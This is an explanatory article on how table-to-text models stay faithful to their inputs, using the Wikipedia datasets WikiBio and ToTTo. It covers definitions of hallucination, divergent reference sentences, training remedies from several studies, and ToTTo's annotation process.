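# Wikipedia Table-to-Text Datasets as Tests of Whether Language Models Stay Faithful to Their Inputs

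## What does it mean for a sentence to be faithful to a table?

Table-to-text generation is the task of turning a table into a sentence or short passage that describes it. It is part of a wider field, data-to-text generation, whose older systems used hand-written rules to produce text such as weather forecasts from meteorological measurements. Neural language models now do much of this work. They write fluently but sometimes add details that appear nowhere in the table, and readers can't tell from the prose alone which details those are. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (September 2026) still listed this problem as a central limitation of the field.

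Much of the research on faithfulness to tables relies on two collections of Wikipedia tables, WikiBio (2016) and ToTTo (2020). Both pair each table with a reference sentence, a human-written description used as the target output.

### One infobox, several sentences

An infobox is the panel of attribute-value pairs at the top of many Wikipedia articles. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, reproduce a very small one from WikiBio, whose rows stand here in a different order:

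| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Frank Lino |
| Birth place | Gravesend, Brooklyn, New York, United States |
| Birth date | October 30, 1938 |
| Caption | FBI surveillance photo |

A language model reads a string of text, so a program first writes the table out as a single line, the linearised input. Special markers normally separate the attributes from the values. With colons and vertical bars in their place, Lino's infobox becomes:

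name: Frank Lino | birth place: Gravesend, Brooklyn, New York, United States | birth date: October 30, 1938 | caption: FBI surveillance photo

Suppose that a model, given this line, might produce any of these sentences:

- Frank Lino was born in Brooklyn on October 30, 1938.
- Frank Lino was born in Brooklyn in 1948.
- Frank Lino was a caporegime (a Mafia captain) in the Bonanno crime family.

The infobox supports the sentence with the 1938 date because it lists both the date and the place. The 1948 sentence contradicts the birth-date row. The crime-family sentence is true, and the reference sentence for this infobox contains the same fact, but no row mentions the Bonanno family or Lino's position in it.

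A sentence is faithful to a table if the table supports everything the sentence says, and factual if everything it says is true. The 1938 sentence is both, the 1948 sentence is neither, and the crime-family sentence is factual but not faithful. A sentence can also be faithful but not factual if the table itself is wrong. For example, if a Wikipedia editor had mistyped Lino's birth year as 1983, a model's sentence saying he was "born in 1983" would be faithful to the table but false.

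*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, divides unfaithful statements into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts the input, as the 1948 date does. The input neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic error, which may be true, like Lino's rank in the Mafia, or false. One model that Tian and colleagues tested gave Lino's birth details correctly but then called him "an American criminal defense attorney". Apart from a loose connection to the "FBI" in the caption, that profession has no basis in the input, and the phrase makes the whole sentence unfaithful. Hallucination is the usual name for fluent output with either kind of error.

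### Entailment and omission

Researchers define "support" through entailment, which means that a reader can reasonably infer the sentence from the source. If support required the same words to appear in the table, every paraphrase would count as an error. Lino's infobox has no nationality row, but most readers would accept "American" for someone born in New York. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, do not count paraphrases, or anything else a reader can infer from the source, as hallucinations.

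Some experimenters set a stricter rule. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a prompt for putting a list of facts into English tells the model "Do NOT infer, assume, embellish, or generalize beyond" the literal content. Writing "American" would break that rule. The same output can therefore pass in one study and fail in another, even when everyone agrees on what the table says.

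Entailment can also be used to define omissions. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, check entailment in both directions. If the output does not follow from the input, the output contains a hallucination. If some input fact does not follow from the output, the output omits that fact. "Frank Lino was born in Brooklyn" is faithful even though it omits the date.

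Whether an omission matters depends on the task. A model that describes an infobox in one sentence has to choose among its rows, and some rows, such as the caption of a photograph, don't belong in the opening of a biography. Dušek and Kasner therefore recommend the two-way check only where the output should express every fact, or where someone has already selected the facts to express.

With "⊨" for "entails" and "¬" for "not", the definitions fit in a few lines:

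- Faithful: input ⊨ output.
- Nothing omitted: output ⊨ input.
- Intrinsic error: input ⊨ ¬output.
- Extrinsic error: neither input ⊨ output nor input ⊨ ¬output.

The notation follows van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), which uses it to show that common labelling schemes give different mistakes the same label. Van Deemter's example is a record of a cheap Italian restaurant. "A veggie restaurant" adds something that may or may not be true, while "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the record. Dušek and Kasner's scheme labels both as hallucination plus omission because it has no category for contradiction. A scheme that sorts errors only into intrinsic and extrinsic separates those two, but it gives "a veggie restaurant" the same label as "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", although only the shorter description omits the cuisine and the price.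 An evaluator who wants to know what went wrong needs to record contradiction, addition and omission separately.

A description can contain no hallucinations and still be incomplete. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six specialists examined the outputs of three systems on 100 inputs from WebNLG, a dataset of short fact lists with matching sentences. BART, an older pretrained network, added unsupported facts in 40% of its outputs and left something out in 25%. The language model Llama 3.3 added unsupported facts in 5% and left something out in 6%. A rule-based generator that language-model agents had programmed added no unsupported facts but left something out in 6%.

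### Hallucination and factual error

Outside table-to-text research, "hallucination" often just means a false statement by a language model. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for language models, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for separating hallucination from factuality. They say factuality must be judged against a source of truth outside the model, and they define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's input or training data.

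In one example from Bang and colleagues, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though that is the true location, because the question was about the document. In the other example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. That answer was out of date by the end of 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data.

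In the Mars example, as in the sentence about Lino and the Bonannos, the model replaces or supplements its source with outside knowledge that happens to be correct. But Bang and colleagues define the terms differently. They count any output inconsistent with the input as an intrinsic hallucination, including output that the input merely fails to support, and reserve "extrinsic" for inconsistency with the training data. By their definitions, both the 1948 date and the crime-family sentence are intrinsic. Intrinsic-error rates from HalluLens and from table-to-text studies therefore measure different things.

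Other papers define these terms differently. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give the definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors that most papers cite. They note that some researchers use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, as a synonym for faithfulness. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material". Because of the "or", the crime-family sentence would count as faithful. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when the model has misused material from the input, even if nothing in the input contradicts the result. If a model called Lino an FBI photographer, it would have misused the caption, so the error would be intrinsic under their definition and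 extrinsic under Ji and colleagues'.

Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, observes that most definitions of hallucination are based on untruth, and proposes that the term also cover true statements that mislead. In one basketball report, a sentence about the player who led the Grizzlies came just before "Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts", which suggests that Thomas also played for the Grizzlies. He did score 15 points, but for the other team. A program that looked up his name and his points in the table would find both correct.

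In practice, the most common test is whether the output agrees with the input. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that most compared outputs with the source. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and the surveyors could not determine what evaluators had checked the outputs against in eleven. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) sensibly concludes that anyone reporting a hallucination should first specify what the output is supposed to agree with.

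Beyond terminology, researchers also disagree about whether a true addition is a fault at all. Maynez and colleagues think it need not be. In their study of one-sentence news summaries, a model added the year of a London mayoral election, 2016, which the article did not mention but a reader might find useful. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were erroneous, so tolerating helpful additions would have let in far more bad ones. According to Ji and colleagues, tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarisation and data-to-text generation, and higher in dialogue systems, which also have to keep a user engaged. In a test of whether a model keeps to its source, a true addition is as much a failure as a false one.

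### Why tables, and why Wikipedia

Faithfulness is easier to check against a table than against an ordinary document. To show that a claim in a news summary is unsupported, a checker has to read the whole article and make sure that no sentence or combination of sentences supports it. A table is shorter, and its facts are in separate cells, so a checker can point to the cell that supports a birth date, or read a dozen rows and confirm that none gives a profession. Tian and colleagues call this "a relatively easy setting to objectively evaluate the faithfulness of generation".

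*ToTTo* (Parikh and Wang, 2021), a Google article introducing the dataset of that name, shows a WikiBio infobox for Constant Vanden Stock, a Belgian football player. A neural model asked to summarise the infobox described him as an American figure skater. The sentence is good English, and someone who had never heard of Vanden Stock could easily believe it, but the same reader could reject it by checking the infobox, without knowing anything about Belgian football.

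Tables make faithfulness easier to judge, but some sentences can't be checked against a single cell because they depend on counting rows or comparing columns.

Wikipedia has many tables paired with text. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced WikiBio, a dataset of 728,321 biographies with infoboxes. Earlier datasets of weather reports and robot football commentary contained at most a few tens of thousands of records and had vocabularies of about 350 words each, while WikiBio's has more than 400,000. ToTTo's tables cover sport, countries, the performing arts, politics and many other subjects, so a model cannot rely on a few stock phrases.

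Researchers who pay people to write descriptions from scratch usually get sentences that match the data, but Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *ToTTo* that such sentences often lack variety in structure and style. Wikipedia's editors have already written natural sentences on the same page as the table, which researchers can use for free.

Those editors, however, were writing for readers of the whole page, not just the table. The reference sentence for Frank Lino mentions a nickname, his Sicilian-American background, his rank in the Bonanno family and his later career as an informant. Almost none of this is in the infobox. A reference that contains information its table does not support is called divergent. WikiBio uses the opening sentences of articles unedited, whereas ToTTo's annotators edited their sentences to fit the tables. Unedited references make it hard to tell whether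 an error comes from the model or from its training data. A model that gives someone an unsupported profession may have misread the infobox, or it may have learned from thousands of examples that biographies mention professions whether or not the infobox does.

Divergent references distort scoring as well as training. BLEU, the usual automatic score, counts the word sequences, typically one to four words long, that a generated sentence shares with one or more reference sentences, and penalises outputs that are too short. It does not use the table. If a model reproduced Lino's reference sentence with 1948 in place of 1938, it would keep nearly all of the shared sequences and score very well, even though the date would contradict the infobox and several other claims would have no support in it. The plain sentence about his birth in Brooklyn would score far worse, although it is entirely faithful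 to the table.

Real systems show a milder version of the same mismatch. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) compared models that write one word after another with diffusion models, which fill in a masked text over several passes. On ToTTo, greater similarity to the reference did not consistently mean greater faithfulness to the table, even though ToTTo's references are much cleaner than WikiBio's.

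## Why do WikiBio's reference sentences say more than the infobox, and what do models learn from them?

### How WikiBio pairs infoboxes with text

Lebret and colleagues built WikiBio from every biography in the September 2015 English Wikipedia that had an infobox and was listed by WikiProject Biography, a group of volunteer editors. A program paired each infobox with the first sentence of its article, and nobody checked whether the infobox supported the sentence.

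Hugging Face's download page for the dataset, *WikiBio*, lists 582,659 pairs for training, 72,831 for validation (choosing a model's settings during development) and 72,831 for testing. The average infobox has 53.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The average first sentence has 26.1, of which only 9.5 also occur in the infobox. Many of the others are words like "was" and "a", which need no support, so the count doesn't show how much of a sentence is unsupported.

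The downloadable version of WikiBio often includes text beyond the first sentence. For Pope Michael III of Alexandria, the infobox lists his title, the dates of his reign, his predecessor and his burial place. The paired text also says that in 882 the governor of Egypt forced him to pay heavy contributions and that he had to sell a church to raise the money, none of which is in the infobox.

Most studies use only the first sentence of the article as the reference, but even that often includes facts missing from the infobox. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the infobox of Kian Emadi, which has eight rows about his name and his cycling career. The reference sentence gives his date of birth and calls him British, but the infobox has no row for either. Wikipedia's editors can fill in an infobox and write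 an opening sentence at different times, and nothing forces the two to match. Lebret and colleagues noticed, for example, that the infobox of the linguist Frederick Parker-Rhodes gave a different birth month from the first sentence of his article. A model that correctly copied the month from the infobox would lose points for disagreeing with the reference.

Some papers use the name WikiBio for an unrelated dataset of biographies that GPT-3 wrote about 238 people. Annotators compared those biographies with Wikipedia articles (*Generation Constraint Scaling Can Mitigate Hallucination*, 2024). Results on that dataset measure factuality and don't involve infoboxes.

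### How many references are divergent?

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, asked crowdworkers whether each reference mentioned only information that a reader could infer from its infobox. Three workers judged each pair, and by majority vote 62% of the references were divergent, meaning that they included other information. Many later papers repeat this figure.

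The workers often disagreed. Dhingra and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of the time that two judges of the same item agree, and Pₑ is the proportion expected if they chose labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The workers' kappa was 0.30, which researchers usually call "fair".

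If 40% of the votes were "supported" and 60% "not supported", two workers voting at random in those proportions would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that two workers judging the same reference agreed about 66% of the time. With three workers per reference, roughly half the verdicts would be unanimous and half would be two to one. Dhingra and colleagues found that workers sometimes differed over what a reader can reasonably infer, so many of the split votes may have concerned cases like a nationality guessed from a birthplace.

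The 62% is therefore a rough estimate, but Rebuffel and colleagues' annotators got a similar result, finding unsupported information in 68.0% of a sample of references. Most divergent references are still partly supported, however. Rebuffel and colleagues' automatic labelling method marked about 24% of the words in the references as unsupported. The true proportion is probably somewhat higher, because the method found only about 60% of the words that human annotators had marked.

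Dhingra and colleagues also tested whether people preferred the references to sentences written by models. Workers saw an infobox with two sentences and chose the better summary, judging by how natural, faithful and informative each was. The researchers collected 8,800 choices on 1,100 infoboxes and used Thurstone's method to place each system on a common scale according to how often people preferred it. A pointer-generator network, a neural model that can copy words from its input, scored 0.40, higher than the references at 0.20. A system that filled in fixed templates scored −0.19.

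The instructions told workers to mark a sentence down for any information missing from the table, "even if it is true/valuable information", so a sentence that sticks to the infobox can score higher than a more informative one. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model wrote better biographies than Wikipedia's editors. But the rule is the right one for a test of faithfulness, and by that standard the reference sentences were worse than the output of a system trained on them.

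### Why training rewards unsupported detail

A model trained on WikiBio learns to predict each reference sentence one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the infobox and the words so far. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss:

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, infobox)

Here wₜ is the word at position t in the reference. The loss is small when the model gives high probabilities to the words the editor wrote, whether or not the infobox supports them.

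In Kian Emadi's reference, the word after "is a" is "British". If the model gives "British" a probability of 0.01, that word adds 4.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms), but at 0.3 it adds only 1.2. The infobox has no nationality row, but the model can raise the probability by learning that biographies usually give a nationality at this point, and that certain names, sports and teams make some nationalities more likely. After many thousands of such examples, it will guess a nationality for a new person whose infobox doesn't give one, which is unfaithful to the infobox even though the guess will often be true.

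Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2018), in *Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data*, illustrate the same process with the phrase "from 1914" in a sentence about the film-maker Robert Flaherty's marriage. His infobox doesn't say when he married. Such phrases are so common in sentences about marriages and club memberships that a model learns to produce them regardless of the input. Most models of the time had an attention mechanism, which weights each part of the input when the model chooses a word. The mechanism has to distribute its weights even when no part of the input explains the word, so it doesn't prevent the model from memorising the phrase.

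Lebret and colleagues had already pointed out that their loss penalized a wrong nationality or occupation no more than a wrong "a" or "the". One version of their model described Parker-Rhodes, a linguist and expert on fungi, as an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton.

Trained models nevertheless tend to add less than their references do. For *SynthBio*, Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) trained T5, a pretrained language model, on WikiBio and asked people to rate its outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 4. The references averaged 2.5. With sampling, which picks at random among likely words in proportion to their probability, the model's outputs averaged 2.3. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence overall, they averaged 3.16. So the model seems to have learned to add about as much as its references do, and beam search seems to have kept some of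 those additions out of its outputs. A specific detail such as the name of a band has thousands of alternatives, so a sentence containing any one of them is unlikely to be the most probable. "American" has far fewer alternatives, which may be why unsupported nationalities are so persistent.

### Confident decoding

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried several ways to train models on WikiBio without teaching them to add unsupported details. The models were small and are now obsolete, but the experiments are still useful tests of whether references that diverge from the infobox cause hallucination.

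Tian and colleagues started from the idea that a model hallucinates when it writes a word that carries information without attending to the input. They gave each word a confidence score:

C = A + (1 − A) × P_B

A is an attention score between 0 and 1 that measures how much the choice of the word depends on the infobox. P_B is the probability of the word according to a second, smaller language model, which learns the stock phrasing of biographies but little about particular people. A word scores well if it either draws on the infobox or belongs to the stock phrasing. With made-up but realistic values:

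| Word | A | P_B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| "Michael", from the name row | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| "author", with no supporting row | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

During training, a program randomly keeps or skips each word of the reference, and is more likely to keep words with higher confidence. The main model learns only from the words that remain. The confidence score improves during the same training, so the program gets better at skipping unsupported words. When the finished model writes a sentence, it also favours words with high confidence. One version replaces any word below a confidence threshold with a blank marker, which a program later deletes.

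An ordinary pointer-generator had called the mobster Frank Lino "an American criminal defense attorney". The new model gave the same birth details but ended with "is an American." It dropped the invented profession but left the sentence unfinished, with no occupation where a reader expects one.

The method uses attention as a sign of support, but a model can attend strongly to the infobox while writing a word the infobox doesn't support. If it attended strongly to "FBI" in Lino's caption while writing "attorney", for example, the unsupported word would get a high confidence score.

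### Hallucination as a label

In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) leaves the model and the references unchanged and adds a tag to the input. A program estimates how much unsupported material each reference contains, sorts the training pairs into five groups from cleanest to noisiest, and puts the group's tag in front of the infobox. The model trains on every pair and learns what kind of sentence goes with each tag. When it describes a new infobox, it always receives the "cleanest" tag.

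Filippova estimated the noise in two ways. One is the proportion of the reference's distinct words that don't appear in the infobox. This is simple, but it counts paraphrases and obvious inferences as noise. For example, the reference for Ozren Nedoklan calls him a Yugoslav footballer and manager. His infobox has no occupation row, so the sentence gets a high noise score, even though his clubs and his years as a manager make both occupations clear.

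The other estimate compares two language models, only one of which is given the infobox. If the infobox gives a month of birth, the model with the infobox should predict the month much better. If the next word is a nationality that the infobox doesn't mention, that model may predict an occupation from one of the rows, while the other still gives nationalities some probability. The noise score is the proportion of words that the model with the infobox gets wrong and that the other model gives a higher probability, and it is zero for Nedoklan's reference.

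This experiment is good evidence about the cause of hallucination because the model and the training pairs stay the same. If a tag for references that add little makes the model add less, the model must have learned to associate different training pairs with different amounts of added material. The tag may also affect length, since short references tend to contain less unsupported material. Filippova acknowledges this for the word-overlap score. But the two-model score seems to select references on more than length, and using it didn't reduce the number of infobox cells that the outputs covered.

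### Control word by word

A single score for a whole reference doesn't separate supported words from unsupported ones. In "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", only "Italian" lacks support, and the rest is good training material. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore labelled individual words.

Their program gives a noun, adjective or number the top score if it appears in the infobox. Otherwise, the score depends on how often the word occurs in references whose infoboxes contain the same rows. It then averages the scores within each phrase, so all the words in "born 29 July 1992" receive the same label. The labels agreed with human annotators on 87.5% of words.

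The model produces text with three decoders, one each for content, hallucination and fluency. A weighted sum of their internal states determines the next word. When the model trains on a word that the infobox supports, the content and fluency decoders each have a weight of 0.5 and the hallucination decoder has a weight of 0. On an unsupported word such as "Italian", the content and hallucination decoders swap weights. The model can then still learn from unsupported words how to form complete sentences, but the content decoder doesn't learn to produce those words. For new infoboxes, the researchers set the weights to 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

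The three-decoder model still adds some unsupported details. The infobox for the historian Wayne R. Dynes gives his name, date of birth and occupations. The model lists his occupations correctly, but it also calls him American.

### What the remedies gained and gave up

Each study had people rate a sample of outputs:

| Study | System | Faithful | Infobox cells covered | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
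| Tian and colleagues | Ordinary pointer-generator | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% |
| | With confident decoding | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% |
| Filippova | Ordinary model | 51% | 4.5 | 90% |
| | Tag from word overlap | 76% | 4.3 | 93% |
| | Tag from two language models | 66% | 4.5 | 96% |
| Rebuffel and colleagues | Unsupported words deleted from training references | 86.1% | 4.07 | 93.5% |
| | Three decoders | 76.6% | 4.46 | 99.6% |

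The percentages are comparable only within a study. Tian and colleagues' raters accepted a detail if either the infobox or the reference supported it, so a model could get credit for a true fact that its input didn't support. Filippova's raters accepted details supported by the infobox or ordinary background knowledge. They could also grade a sentence "mostly faithful", which they often did for inferences such as calling someone born in Paris French. When they rated Tian and colleagues' model, they called 68% of its sentences faithful and another 24% mostly faithful, compared with its score of 86.8% in the original study.

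Within each study, reducing hallucination often meant including less information. The model with confident decoding wrote shorter sentences, averaging 17.0 words instead of 19.1, and covered slightly fewer cells. A second version used a different network and the blank marker. A strict threshold raised its faithfulness from 75.6% to 84.8% but reduced its fluency from 95.2% to 89.6%. A milder threshold raised faithfulness by only about four points but did not reduce fluency.

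Deleting the unsupported words from the references before training gave the highest faithfulness in Rebuffel and colleagues' study, but it also had the clearest drawback. The model learned from broken sentences and tended to write truncated ones. Its whole description of Dynes was that he "is a professor". The three-decoder model covered more cells and was more fluent, but it was about ten points less faithful. Filippova's two-model tag comes closest to an improvement without a drawback, with 15 points more faithfulness than the ordinary model, the same coverage and better fluency.

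Rebuffel and colleagues did not have people rate the ordinary version of their model on WikiBio, so we can't tell from the table how much the three decoders improved it. They did make that comparison on ToTTo, using the original Wikipedia sentences before annotators edited them. Raters found no errors in 55.9% of the three-decoder model's outputs and 20.6% of the ordinary model's.

### Does cleaner training data make models more faithful?

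If divergent references cause hallucination, training only on the cleaner ones should reduce it. Filippova tried this with the cleanest fifth of WikiBio, as measured by word overlap. On PARENT, an automatic score that checks outputs against the table as well as the reference, precision barely rose, from 75.9 to 76.3, while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. However, the model also had 80% less training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of cleaner references.

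Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, studied WIKIPERSON, a dataset similar to WikiBio but with longer biographies. They counted each text's unsupported entities, meaning names, places, dates and other entities that match nothing in its table. They then trained BART on the 5% of pairs with the fewest unsupported entities and, to keep the amount of data constant, compared it with BART trained on a random 5%. The model trained on the random sample produced 9.4 unsupported entities per 100 words, and the model trained on the cleaner sample produced 1.8. Both models mentioned over 98% of the table's records.

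This is strong evidence that noise in the training pairs causes hallucination, at least for models trained this way. Using the same count of unsupported entities to select the training pairs and score the outputs could exaggerate the effect, but human annotators agreed with 93.7% of the program's decisions about unsupported entities. BART could already write fluent English from its pretraining, whereas Filippova's model had to learn that from WikiBio too, which may be why so little data was enough for BART but not for Filippova's model.

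Liu and colleagues also shortened the references, because later sentences tended to contain more unsupported material. When they kept only the first sentence, unsupported entities in the training data fell from 9.6 to 6.0 per 100 words, and in BART's output from 9.9 to 4.3. But BART then mentioned 75.4% of the table's records, down from 98.3%, because the shortened references left out many of them.

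In another experiment, Liu and colleagues changed the inputs but not the references. During training, they added to each input the entities that appeared only in the reference, so the input contained every name and date the model had to write. They also gave the model a plan of which facts belonged in which sentence. Human annotators marked 20.9% of the words as hallucinated in the output of ordinary BART, 15.3% with a plan alone, and 8.1% with both the plan and the added entities. The references still contained every detail that the original tables lacked, so the problem was the mismatch between input and reference. The improved model wrote about half as much text but still covered nearly all the records.

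Divergent references can't be the only cause of hallucination, because models trained on ToTTo's cleaned references still hallucinate, as Tian and colleagues point out. They argue that the deeper problem is that models learn wrong correlations from their training data. A model could connect "FBI" with attorneys even if every reference were faithful.

### A cleaner set for evaluation

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata asked crowdworkers to revise 200 multi-sentence biographies used as test references in a version of WikiBio. The crowdworkers deleted whatever the infobox didn't support and rewrote the rest as well-formed text. The same outputs from an ordinary neural model scored 13.46 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, against the original biographies and 35.89 against the revised ones.

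Some of that increase is due to BLEU's penalty for short outputs, since the models wrote much less than Wikipedia's editors. Even so, the original score reflected the references more than the model. The choice of references also affected comparisons between models. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata had trained another version to predict, for each word, whether the input supported it. That version scored 0.11 points higher than the ordinary model against the original biographies and 1.29 points higher against the revised ones.

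People also ranked the revised biographies against the outputs of four systems for faithfulness and fluency. The revised text came first 47% of the time, and no system came first in more than about 15% of cases. A trained model had beaten the unedited references in Dhingra and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different models and text lengths, but the contrast suggests that Wikipedia's sentences lost because of the information they added, not the quality of their writing.

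### Models that never trained on WikiBio

Most language models today do this task from an infobox and a user's instruction, perhaps with a few examples, without being trained on WikiBio pairs for it. They can't have learned from those pairs to go beyond the infobox unless the dataset was in their general training data.

Prompted models also add unsupported detail. To build SynthBio, a test set about fictional people, Yuan and colleagues gave a language model with 137 billion parameters an infobox and three example biographies they had written. Human raters then had to remove anything a reader couldn't infer from the infobox. They rejected 43% of the 8,304 biographies as beyond repair and edited nearly all the others. The raters were also correcting clumsy writing and formatting, so the 43% is not a hallucination rate, and the model dates from 2021. Still, the result shows that a model can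 need heavy correction without training on WikiBio's pairs.

A weaker form of the explanation may still apply. General training data contain many biographies with no infobox, and a model can learn from them that a nationality and an occupation usually follow "is a". It can then state both even when the infobox lists neither. Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, adding ToTTo examples to one model's prompt raised its BLEU score from 11.3 to 22.0 but lowered its average entailment score against the table from 0.78 to 0.52.

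Two studies of newer models seem to link divergent references to worse output, but neither shows that the references are the cause. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) found that T5, BLOOM and Llama 2 all scored lower on examples with more divergent references. Some of its measures, including BLEU, compare the output with the reference, so even a faithful sentence would score lower on those examples. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) measured factual consistency instead and still found a decline for every model.

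The reference and the model's output probably both add details because the table has little in it. The editor drew on knowledge of the subject to fill the gaps, while the model used whatever words usually come next. The model can't have copied the reference's additions, because it doesn't see the reference for the example it is tested on.

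## How does ToTTo make its reference sentences match the table?

WikiBio's reference sentences are natural, but nobody checked them against the infoboxes. For ToTTo, Parikh, Wang and colleagues also took sentences from Wikipedia, but had annotators remove whatever the table didn't support. They excluded infoboxes to avoid overlap with WikiBio, so the tables come mostly from the body of articles. Typical tables list an athlete's results, an actor's roles or the votes in an election.

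### Finding sentences that might describe a table

Most sentences in an article have nothing to do with its tables. A program looked for likely pairs in three ways:

- **Number matching** pairs a table with a sentence on the same page if they share a number that is not a date and has at least three non-zero digits.
- **Cell matching** pairs them if the sentence matches at least three different cells in one row.
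- **Hyperlink matching** works across pages. If a sentence links to a page whose title starts with "List", and the table on that page links back to the sentence's page, the program pairs the two.

Number matching produced 35.8% of the pairs, cell matching 29.4% and hyperlinks 34.7%. Number matching finds most of the sentences about statistics and is the main way election tables enter the dataset. If a sentence and a results table in the same article both give a candidate's total as 17,482 votes, the program pairs them, whatever else the sentence contains. Hyperlinks add variety but also more noise, because a sentence may be only distantly related to the list it links to.

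A match doesn't show that the table supports the sentence. Parikh, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the article on Gabriele Becker, a German sprinter. The original sentence begins "After winning the German under-23 100 m title" and adds that Becker was selected for the 1995 World Championships in Athletics, both individually and in the relay. The article's table of international competitions includes these results, given here without the venues and with the columns in a different order:

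| Competition | Year | Event | Time (s) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Junior Championships | 1994 | 4x100 m relay | 44.78 | 2nd |
| World Championships | 1995 | 100 m | 11.54 | 7th (quarter-finals) |
| World Championships | 1995 | 4x100 m relay | 43.01 | 3rd |

Cell matching probably found this pair because "1995", "World Championships" and "100 m" all appear in one row. But in the sentence, "100 m" refers to the German title, which isn't in the table, so that match is a coincidence.

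### Editing the sentence

An annotator first checked that the table was readable, as 99.5% of tables were, and then highlighted the cells that supported the sentence. A cell supported a phrase if the phrase's meaning was written in it or could be inferred from it. The page metadata (the page title, section title and opening section text) also counted as support. In Becker's table, the annotator highlighted cells supporting "1995", "World Championships", "individually" and "relay". The word "individually" isn't in the table, but a reader can infer it because the 100 metres is an individual event.

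If the table supported no part of the sentence, the pair did not enter the dataset. Only 69.7% of the candidate pairs matched by the program had any support.

The annotator then deleted every unsupported phrase, without rewriting anything yet. The annotator cut the German title and the words "was selected to run" from Becker's sentence, since the table shows that she ran but not how she was chosen. This left "she at the 1995 World Championships in both individually and in the relay". Deletion changed 85.3% of sentences and reduced the average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9.

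Next, the annotator replaced a pronoun or other ambiguous phrase with a name from the table or page metadata, and repaired the grammar. The annotator changed "She" to "Gabriele Becker" and added the verb "competed". Annotators could make only one such replacement, because they had added too much clarification when allowed more. This step changed 68.3% of sentences and raised the average length to 17.2 tokens.

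Finally, a second group of annotators corrected the remaining errors with the table in front of them. They edited 27.0% of sentences, and the average length rose slightly to 17.4 tokens. In Becker's case they removed a stray "in", which gave the final reference:

"Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay."

The relay team's third-place finish is missing from the reference. Annotators removed what the table didn't support but didn't add facts the original writer had left out.

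Deletion can also remove the point of a sentence. A Wikipedia editor wrote that the runner Alan Webb failed to qualify for the Beijing Olympics after finishing fifth in the US trials. The reference keeps his fifth place and time but omits his failure to qualify. Another sentence, about the ages of the 17,219 inhabitants of Rawdat Al Khail, was reduced to a statement of the population.

In a sample of 100 references, Parikh, Wang and colleagues found that 21% still required logical, numerical or similar reasoning, 13% required comparisons between rows, columns or cells, and 12% required background information. For example, one reference mentions an American football player's "eleven NFL seasons", a number found by counting rows.

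The reference sentence for the footballer Ken Fujita is more doubtful. His table has rows for 1998 and 2001 but none in between, and the reference says that he joined a club in 2001 "After 2 years blank". The gap could mean that Fujita played for no club in those years, or only that Wikipedia's editors had no figures for them. An annotator would call the sentence supported only if they accepted the first reading.

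### How much did the annotators agree?

The finished dataset has 120,761 examples for training, 7,700 for development and 7,700 for testing. More than half come from articles about sport or countries. The median table has 87 cells, of which annotators highlighted three.

Three annotators worked on each development and test example, so Parikh, Wang and colleagues could measure agreement at every step. On the development set, all three highlighted exactly the same cells 73.74% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.856, far above the 0.30 for judgements of whether WikiBio's references were divergent. The tasks differ, so the two kappas aren't strictly comparable, but annotators seem to find it easier to point to supporting cells than to judge a whole sentence.

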